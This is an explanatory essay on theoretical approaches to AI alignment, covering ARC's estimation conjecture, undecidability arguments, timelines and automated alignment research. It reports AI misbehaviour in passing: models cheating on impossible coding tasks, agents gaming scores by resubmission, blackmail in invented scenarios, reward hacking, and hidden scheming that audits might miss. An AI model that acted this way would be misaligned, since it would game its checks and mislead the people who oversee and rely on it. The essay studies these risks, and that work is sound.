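The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to calculate from a network's weights how often it will misbehave, without waiting for an example of misbehaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network architecture has an algorithm that can do this kind of estimate, given the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure. Under this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, the algorithm estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as running random inputs through it for the same computing time. It must do so without assuming that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. The advantage would be greatest for rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate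 its probability. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three chances separately, with about 3 million trials in total, and multiply them.

So far, this works best for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for simple networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed to reach the same accuracy. The method treats the activity in each layer as roughly a bell curve and corrects for the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC hopes to record these as they form. It has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights has been trained. An ARC researcher writes in an overview of its work that the group doesn't fully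 understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use such structure, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". If the method succeeded, developers could estimate, without running the CoinRun agent, how often it would miss a moved coin, but they would still have to specify that missing the coin counts as a failure.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that no method can verify alignment, citing a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI by defining alignment through a judge that accepts or rejects a system's outputs.

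The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect alignment checker exists, and let M be any program and w any input. We can build a new program that runs M on w and then, if M finishes, behaves exactly like an assistant known to be aligned. If M runs forever, the new program never answers anyone, which counts here as misaligned. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist. If silence counts as aligned, the same proof works with a misaligned assistant in place of the aligned one.

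This rules out a universal checker that always gives the right answer. But *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from deciding the question for a particular program. Engineers could prove things about seL4 because they needed a proof for one program, not a method for all of them. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". A gatekeeper does this in effect, so it blocks some safe outputs.

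The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever. Running a CoinRun agent on a level with a time limit shows whether it gets the coin. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens and writes a limited number has finitely many possible conversations, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of that length. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem does not address.

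*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. An AI system might therefore be safe even though its safety can't be proved in the chosen formal system. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can accept this limit because they need only enough provably safe outputs to be useful, not a proof for every safe output.

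### What it costs to agree with an AI

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has studied a limit that would remain even if computing power were free. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. N agents, some of them human, start with different beliefs about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. They exchange messages until any two of them give almost the same expected score on every objective, to within ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, they must exchange at least on the order of

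M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, however rational they are and however much computing power they have.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the formula alone requires little communication. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, it gives about 1,700 bits for ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 1%, and about 27 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes, for a million objectives and two agents. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

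A stronger bound also grows with D, the number of states that an objective can distinguish:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With two objectives, two agents and a ν of 0.5, a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts would require about 4 billion bits, but one described by 100 facts would require about 5 × 10³⁰. This bound covers only conversations in which the agents first establish a shared prior in a particular way, and in which no single bit can change the odds by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, with a cost that grows in proportion to D, so the problem is expensive but not impossible.

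Agents with limited computing power fare worse. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents have a shared prior and a very loose standard of agreement, and the upper limit on the steps they need is 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros. This limit is for one procedure, which also requires the agents to pass for perfect Bayesians, so agreement may take fewer steps. Nayebi's lower bound for agents that learn by sampling is more informative. If their beliefs differ only about an event with a chance of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to detect the difference.

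Nayebi infers from such results that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough world. The theorems show that sampling can miss rare disagreements, but not that a trained system will exploit them. They are also worst-case results. For each bound, Nayebi constructs objectives and beliefs that are hard to reconcile, and human values may have more structure than these.

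The bounds do not rule out aligning an AI to a short list of objectives and concentrating effort on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm. Nayebi recommends this approach and has proposed such a list for corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. Like the CoinRun fix, the approach works only if developers know which situations matter. Agreement is also only part of alignment, since an AI could predict a person's judgements perfectly and still pursue something else.

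### What would settle the dispute

The strongest result for the learning-theoretic agenda would be an efficient algorithm that has a proven regret bound and learns a game like CoinRun from its images about as well as a neural network does. A proof that some practical way of training networks satisfies such a bound would be just as good. A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn any class of partial models rich enough to be useful would confirm Wyeth's doubts.

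To test singular learning theory, researchers need to publish forecasts before training begins. They would name two goals that fit the same training levels, state which one an agent of practical size will learn, and predict how many training levels must have the coin moved to reverse the result. Correct forecasts in many different environments would be convincing even without a theorem about gradient descent. If ordinary curvature predicted the outcomes equally well, developers would have a useful tool but no reason to prefer this theory.

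Supporters of natural abstractions could train some agents to predict levels where the coin is always beside the wall, and others to predict levels where the coin and wall are often apart. The theory implies that the first group should have one latent for the end of the level, while the second should have separate latents for the coin and the wall. Researchers would have to find these variables without using human labels and show that changing them redirects the agent. If networks predicted the levels equally well without any variable close to a natural latent, there would be much less reason to think the programme explains what they learn.

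The dispute over guaranteed safe AI is mostly about the world model. To settle it, someone would have to run a gatekeeper in a place whose rules nobody has written down, such as a hospital pharmacy, and have a separate team look for harm that the model leaves out. If the team kept finding such harm after repeated repairs to the model, the critics would be right about world models, even if the proofs were sound. If the team stopped finding any while the AI still did useful work, supporters would have the demonstration that ARIA originally planned and then dropped.

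## Whether theory can be ready in time

Those tests would take years to run, and a theory of alignment is useful only if it is ready before developers train a system whose mistakes nobody can undo. Researchers disagree about how much time that leaves and whether theory is the best use of it.

### The case for theory first

Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth accepts that this would probably be enough for AI if people could see the problems. He concludes that most of the danger must lie in the cases where they can't, and that researchers should work on those cases.

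Such cases include a sudden jump in abilities and an AI that deliberately deceives its developers, but Wentworth thinks simpler failures are more likely. Suppose a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The easiest way is to delete the messages, so the software starts to fail silently. He argues that the same flaw affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they like. This training removes the faults that raters notice and favours those they overlook, even if the model is too weak to deceive anyone on purpose.

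People can also miss a danger that nobody is hiding, because they don't ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans, without asking whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. Consulting more AIs may not help if the person can't judge which one is right. If one adviser warned a medieval lord that a powder would explode and another said it gave visions of distant places, a lord who had never seen gunpowder could not tell which to believe.

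These examples show that testing can miss serious problems, but they don't show that a theory would catch them. A proof about the generator would cover only the dangers named in its specification, so someone would still have to think of the bomb and include it. Theory has more to offer on human feedback, where Friedl and colleagues have already proved that even perfect ratings during training can leave a system with the wrong goal.

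In *AI alignment metastrategy*, from the end of 2023, Kosoy proposes stopping as much other work on AI capabilities as possible while researchers develop the theory of agents. Once the theory supports a safety protocol with high confidence, they would test it in experiments that could do little harm if the theory were wrong. They would return to the theory if a test failed and try something slightly more ambitious if it succeeded, continuing until they could build an AI that protects people from dangerous AIs.

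AI companies work in the opposite order. They find a new capability, try to align the system that has it, check the result and move on to the next capability. Kosoy objects that the capability may leak to less careful developers before the first company has aligned its system. A large innovation could also make earlier alignment methods useless just when the new system most needs them. Checking the result also requires a way to measure alignment. Commercial success can't be that measure, because AIs might do what people want only while people have power over them.

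In her interview with Petillo, she adds that without a theory to explain a trend, researchers would have no warning of a sudden change in it. UK AISI similarly argues that without a theory, developers are training models by trial and error and hoping for a good result.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that, as far as she could tell, companies judged alignment only by whether the product was good enough to sell. That no longer fairly describes Anthropic, which found and corrected blackmail in invented scenarios, though no customer had complained of it. But Anthropic admits that its audits can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action, which supports her point about measurement. She also asks how anyone would know that a tool for reading an AI's motives worked without a theory or some other reliable method to compare it with. Researchers can partly answer this by planting a goal in a model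 and testing whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. Consistent success would weaken her objection, though goals that arise by themselves in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

### The case for experiment first

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes the opposing view. It argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often from crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in aligning deep learning systems will probably come the same way. The essay is sceptical of ARC's attempt to align them with mathematical proofs.

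Theory alone may also go astray. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that, outside formal systems, small errors accumulate until a long chain of reasoning is worthless, unless someone checks it against the world along the way. If each step is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a 20-step chain has a 36% chance of being right throughout, and a 50-step chain has an 8% chance.

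A correct proof shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but people still have to choose the definitions and decide what the theorem means for a real system. Experiments can also reveal errors in proofs. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical tests produced counterexamples to their resampling theorem before anyone found the flaw in the argument.

A comment on Wentworth's 2025 update to his research plan gives an example from singular learning theory. The commenter conjectures that the time gradient descent takes to reach a solution grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece the network must learn in one go. If a piece with k parts takes about e^(ck) steps and c is 0.1, a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place would take about 10⁴³ steps. A solution of the same size that the network could learn in 20 useful chunks of 50 parts would take about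 3,000. The free energy formula compares only the finished solutions, so it doesn't account for this difference. The commenter had not worked the idea out properly or tested it, but anyone who trains networks would want a theory to address how long learning takes.

Other readers of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) think Wentworth generalises too quickly about concepts. One accuses him of leaping from a few examples to a general theory, the mistake Francis Bacon attributed to Aristotle's followers. Another guesses that existing research contains at least 10,000 contributions as important as Wentworth and Lorell's to the understanding of concepts.

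*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* also responds to Wentworth's point about where the danger lies by arguing that people's actions influence whether trial and error will work. Suppose there is an even chance that it will, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Then 90% of the danger comes from the second case, as Wentworth says. But raising the chance that trial and error works from 50% to 55% would raise the overall chance of survival by 4 percentage points. To do as much good, theory that helped only in the second case would have to raise the chance of survival there from 10% to 18%. The right choice depends on which of these is easier, which Wentworth's argument doesn't settle.

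Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has reportedly held an optimistic version of this view for years. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with him at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they argued about it in 2018 or 2019 (Reed, 2026). As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected that a model trained on a lot of good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as developers scaled it up. Anthropic's later results give this some support, since training Claude on conversations about other people's ethical dilemmas improved how it acted in its own.

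Irving trusts generalisation less, partly because of Sparrow, a model he worked on at Google DeepMind in about 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team taught it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it would write horribly racist poems. The team could see the problem and retrain the model. Irving expects another such change of domain when models become better than the people supervising them. A failure then might be irreversible, whereas a company whose new model turns out weak can try again.

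Developers may have only one chance with the first system that can resist correction, but they can still learn from weaker ones. Researchers disagree about how much of what they learn will carry over to that system. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) discusses whether someone could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it in every situation. The essay calls its discussion unsatisfying and says an attempt to build a superintelligence this way would probably fail.

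Supporters of theory would have good reason to reconsider if developers correctly predicted, before training each of several successive generations of models, where its alignment would fail. Experimenters would have equally good reason to reconsider if a method worked for several generations and then failed without warning.

### How much time is left?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 60-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which hardly affects the trend. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for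 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's results describe tasks that models still fail half the time, and these tasks mostly involve software, where answers are easy to check. Models may remain much worse at work that needs judgement and long-term planning, which Irving considers the largest uncertainty in his own forecast. He thinks people give this possibility too much weight and expects superintelligence in two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20.

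*AI 2027*, a scenario written by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, also expects superintelligence within a few years if nobody intervenes. At the other end of the range, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among its experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

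These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The gap still matters a great deal for theory, because a programme that needs 15 years would finish well before 2050 but not by 2029. Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that she expected dangerous AI to be multiple decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had funded much of the early work on theories of agents, thought there was too little time to complete such a theory and turned to influencing policy.

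### How fast has the theory moved?

| Programme | Start | Theorems | First use in a working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | Regret bounds for bandits (2024) and reinforcement learning (2025) | A bandit agent, 2026 |
| Singular learning theory, applied to alignment | 2020 or 2021 | Watanabe's, mostly much older | LLC estimates in trained networks, 2023; a 9-billion-parameter reward model, 2026 |
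| Natural abstractions | By 2021 | The translation theorem (2025 version) | None |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 2023–24 | Mostly older results from control theory and verification | Proofs about ordinary software, 2026; no gatekeeper for a frontier model |

The programmes that reached working systems fastest started with theorems that others had already proved. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that his group had been studying singular learning theory for three or four years, but Watanabe and his students had by then spent two decades on it. Infra-Bayesianism had to develop its own mathematics and took six years to produce an agent that can play slot machines, a pace too slow to meet any deadline in this decade.

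The pace partly reflects how few people are doing the work. In an undated funding appeal, Kosoy says her group consists of herself and Appel and spent about $400,000 over the previous year. ARIA was one of the group's funders, so the appeal dates from 2024 or later. She was asking for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. Two people working full-time from 2020 to 2026 would have put in 12 person-years, less than it took to verify the seL4 microkernel. Shallow Review estimated that natural abstractions had one to ten full-time researchers. ARIA's £59 million programme is far larger, but it has moved most of its effort to cybersecurity.

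Kosoy told Petillo that the main shortage was of theorists, not data or experiments. Hardly anyone has tried the problems, so the slow progress so far doesn't prove that they are intractable. Recruiting more people might not bring quick solutions, though, because new researchers need years of training in unusual mathematics. Kosoy's appeal lists failing to find a suitable person as the first way the project could go wrong.

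Wentworth's estimates have become more pessimistic. In January 2023, he thought he had better than even odds of aligning AI in 10 to 15 years (The Bayesian Conspiracy, *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth*, 2023). By the end of 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, he called his hope that the field would start progressing much faster "basically dead". He compared most researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He and Lorell had estimated that year that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be on track. If they were allowing about ten years, as one reader supposed, the work would take 30 to 40 years at their existing pace.

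The 2025 update describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem, with the next one still unknown. Natural latents can show that temperature and volume belong in a high-level description of a gas, but they help little in finding the law that relates the two. How a trained network represents such quantities is even less clear. If time is short, Wentworth and Lorell would hand some of the work to AI, but they expect to remain limited by how well people understand the results. They therefore plan to keep working on the foundations until very late.

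The case for funding theory even on short timelines would be much stronger if a small theory group doubled in size and soon produced an efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee. If several larger groups still had only toy examples after five years, it would be hard to keep attributing slow progress to a lack of staff.

### Steam engines and transistors

Hoogland's comparison with steam power offers some guidance on timing. In 1817, a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee to investigate. By Hoogland's account, the committee recommended wrought-iron boilers instead of cast-iron ones, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. It also asked for research into how gases behave at high pressures and temperatures. Thermodynamics, the theory that eventually explained this, came two to five decades later.

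Hoogland uses the story to argue for theory, but it also supports the experimenters. Engineers didn't have to wait for thermodynamics to use the valves and tests, which must have saved lives in the meantime. Theory became more valuable as engineers moved to conditions outside their experience, which is also when Irving expects current alignment methods to become unreliable. The comparison fails on the point that matters most to Kosoy, because a boiler explosion killed a few people and everyone else could learn from it, while the disaster she fears might leave nobody to investigate it.

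Wentworth's preferred analogy is the transistor. In *The Plan*, he expects most of the work of understanding to go into getting from theory to practice, but thinks this is very hard only the first few times. Once one field-effect transistor worked, engineers could invent many related devices without changing the theory much. This is plausible, and it fits the progress of LLC estimation, which went from toy models to a large reward model in three years. But the first practical use of a theory can take decades. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a field-effect transistor in 1925, and nobody made a practical one until the 1950s.

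### Slowing down

Irving draws a different conclusion from the same evidence. He left his job as chief scientist of UK AISI to help found Resolution, which works on theory among other things. But he also thinks governments should slow AI development now, and ideally would have done so already. The leading companies all plan to combine training in good character, AI systems that help to supervise one another, and close monitoring. He thinks this could work, but all the evidence for it comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways. *Sequent*, in which Irving, HT and colleagues announced the organisation now called Resolution, says the companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence before the companies train a superintelligence.

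Irving described three levels of government action to Reed. Any country can prepare defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases without waiting for the others. Shortly before someone trains a very dangerous model, governments could impose a pause of a few months and have companies move staff and computers to safety work. The most ambitious level is a treaty between several countries for a long slowdown. Irving thinks that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough. He also expects the economy to keep growing during a slowdown, because people could spend ten years learning to make better use of existing models.

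The length of the pause matters a great deal to the four programmes. A few months would help researchers apply methods that already exist. Irving points out that companies could then use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which competition would normally rule out. A method with a guarantee might well be that much slower. But a few months would do little for a programme whose next theorem is years away. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that would help such a programme much more. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves a decade to solve alignment.

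Kosoy agrees that regulation could provide more time, and her own plan begins with stopping other work on capabilities. She told Petillo that what matters is how the time is used, and she would use it to develop theory. She rejects an indefinite ban, partly because it would give up enormous benefits. She also thinks enforcing one without advanced AI would probably be much harder than solving alignment.

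Irving's proposal therefore competes less with theory than the experimenters' does, but it depends on an agreement that governments and companies may not reach. He says no company head wants to hear the argument for slowing down without the others. If the companies could give a convincing reason why their methods will still work on superhuman systems, he would lose his main reason for slowing down. If a treaty failed, his worry about those methods would remain, and the theorists would have only a few years.

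### Would a good theory speed up AI?

A theory that explained how networks learn might also help companies build more capable ones, and so leave less time to develop a theory of alignment. Murfet told Filan that this risk depends on whether progress in capabilities is about to stall. If developers can reach dangerous capabilities by continuing as they are, some additional theory adds little danger. If they need a deep new insight, singular learning theory could supply it by showing how to design better architectures.

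In 2024, Murfet thought the evidence favoured the first possibility, since capabilities had advanced with essentially no theory. He thought alignment was a different kind of problem, one that experiments had not helped very much. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. His group tries to avoid topics that look disproportionately useful for capabilities, but he admitted that it has no systematic way to judge them. He said he would think less of the case for theory if companies' experiments were clearly solving the core problems of alignment while capabilities had stalled. METR's measurements have grown since then, which suggests that capabilities have not stalled.

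Kosoy argues that theory is at least less dangerous than trial and error, because a new theorem usually needs further work before anyone can misuse it, while a capability found by trial and error is ready to copy. She also expects a system's risks to be easier to foresee if its abilities rest on mathematics that people understand. Ideally, researchers would leave the theoretical results that directly help capabilities until last.

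That order may be difficult to keep. Compositional learning theory, one of the main topics of Kosoy's group, might produce algorithms that rival deep learning and have strong guarantees. Such an algorithm could greatly advance capabilities, and the guarantees would make it more attractive to build. Patterning can also serve both alignment and capabilities on a small scale, since one of its first experiments made a useful circuit form sooner.

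The danger is small for now because, as far as public evidence shows, none of the four theories has helped anyone train a frontier model. It would become serious if a company used one of them to make training cheaper before anyone had used it to make a system safer.

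## Whether automated research can speed up the theory

Alignment theory has moved slowly partly because few people work on it. AI models could speed it up if they can do some of the research and people can tell their good results from bad ones.

### Resolution's plan

The largest test of this idea is Resolution, which launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Its founders renamed it two weeks later because a former colleague had just started a formal-verification company with the same name. Irving is its chief scientist, and Murfet and Hoogland are among the other founders. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By early August they had nearly 30, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

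Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, its only backer so far. Of that, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Kosoy reported spending $400,000 a year, and the base grant alone would support her two-person group at that rate for 270 years. The money will pay for salaries, work done by AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

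Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first research areas are learning theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help supervise AI more capable than people), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Learning theory includes singular learning theory, and agent foundations is Kosoy and Wentworth's field. The founders don't know which areas will succeed but hope a few will.

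They have two reasons for thinking theory suits automation. The first is that a computer can check a proof. Developers can therefore reward a model for correct proofs, and models are better at work with checkable answers. Reed adds that models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments.

The second reason is that theory and experiment test an idea in different ways. Suppose AI models produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. About 58 ideas pass, of which only 15% are good. If a theoretical test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 11 ideas pass both tests, and 77% of those are good. The founders of Resolution go further, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But the second test adds little if both tests are wrong about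 the same ideas.

### What AI models can prove

Early claims about AI mathematics were unreliable. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in a research-level challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

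In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid of points has 180 such pairs, and some other arrangements of 100 points have more. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number stays below n^(1+c), however small a positive number c is. The disproof means that for some positive c, arbitrarily large arrangements exceed this limit. Mathematicians have built on the result, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed it.

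Those ten advances, from August, include new limits on how densely spheres can pack and a proof that finding even an approximately nearest point of a lattice is hard, a problem related to cryptography. OpenAI published a version of every proof for the proof checker Lean, and Quartz (2026) reports that none of these versions leaves a step unproved. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution and pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

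The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The model that produced them had attempted about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours' work by ChatGPT Pro. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had expanded its tests because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks.

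Many, but not all, of the October proofs have Lean versions. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half the results came out without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 more. A complete Lean check would catch a sign error in a proof. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the manuscripts include only the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

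Even so, the August proofs alone are strong evidence that models can prove important theorems once somebody has stated them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, go further and say that AI has already automated mathematics. "Automated" is too strong while people still choose most of the problems and decide how important the answers are. But such models should be able to help with questions like the conjecture from ARC, which Christiano leads, about estimating a network's behaviour from its weights.

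### Choosing what to prove

An Erdős problem comes with an exact statement, whereas alignment researchers often have to work out what the statement should be. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that models can suggest ways to formalise a concern about alignment but can't yet judge whether a formalisation captures it. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

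The natural abstractions programme illustrates the difference. Wentworth's Telephone theorem was correct, but it didn't compare the concepts of two learners. He and Lorell had to define natural latents before they could ask when one learner's concept translates into another's. Once they had the definition, the exact version of the theorem took only a few lines to prove.

Lorell began using language models after he already had a precise statement about stochastic and deterministic natural latents to prove. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but not whether its bound was tight enough to be useful or whether he was measuring error in the right way.

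The choice of error measure matters a great deal if the theory is meant to prevent disasters. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a learner puts the chance at one in a million. Its error is about 0.12 bits by KL divergence and 0.005 bits by Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the learner instead considers the disaster impossible, the KL divergence becomes infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence hardly changes. A computer can check theorems about either measure, but people have to decide how serious that mistake is. They also have to take a counterexample seriously when a computer finds one, which Wentworth and Lorell at first failed to do.

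Models that prove theorems quickly could still make it easier to choose definitions, by working out what each candidate implies. For instance, Kosoy's original bridge transform implied that a worst-case planner had no reason to prevent a bad computation. A model might have derived this sooner, and Kosoy could then have started looking for a replacement earlier, though someone would still have had to recognise that the implication was a problem.

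### Automated work on known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as researchers on ten alignment failures that already have good measurements, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model. Every method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw one another's results and kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours.

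Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks that measured the failure, and the study rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

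Chen and colleagues say the human and automated results aren't directly comparable, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The scoring made this a serious handicap, since a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging general abilities. The best automated method was also the top scorer of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates its score. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

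The agents mostly adapted known techniques. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own answers with the flattery removed, an approach based on earlier research. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results. This doesn't necessarily count against Resolution's plan to rely on human research taste, because every agent had read the same human-written literature and people had chosen the benchmarks.

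In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65% using about 2,400 training examples, close to the released version's 72%. However, Sonnet had been optimising its method for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes both models, or in its fellowship programme.

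The study is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures people know how to measure. It doesn't help with failures nobody has thought of, which Chen and colleagues name as a way this approach could go wrong.

### How automated alignment could mislead people

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Two of the paper's four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped to found Resolution soon afterwards. The paper argues that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it:

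1. Before releasing a model, researchers need an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing the estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. AI researchers trained on that judgement will make errors that people don't notice.
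4. These errors will probably be harder to find than the errors in human research.
5. Scientists usually discover such errors through later work, but here a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe first.
6. AI researchers must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and nobody knows how to train them to do so reliably.

One difficult task is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't give a powerful model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they test its honesty or study weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the situation they care about.

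Another is combining evidence. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers look for signs of it. Each paper will be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a one-in-four chance of being reassuring if it is. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a million. But suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even if no paper has a calculation error.

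Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth step. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. An AI might also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share biases, and they can produce more research than people have time to read. Some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

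This step has the least direct evidence. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases when given impossible programming tasks, but says many current errors are fairly easy to catch. In the study of automated researchers, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Neither result shows how often errors escape notice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure this, in which one team uses an AI to hide mistakes in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI help.

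Theory partly answers the argument, because one proof could replace many overlapping experiments and a computer could check its logic. People would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe real training, and the paper's concern is about judgements of this kind.

### The founders' doubts

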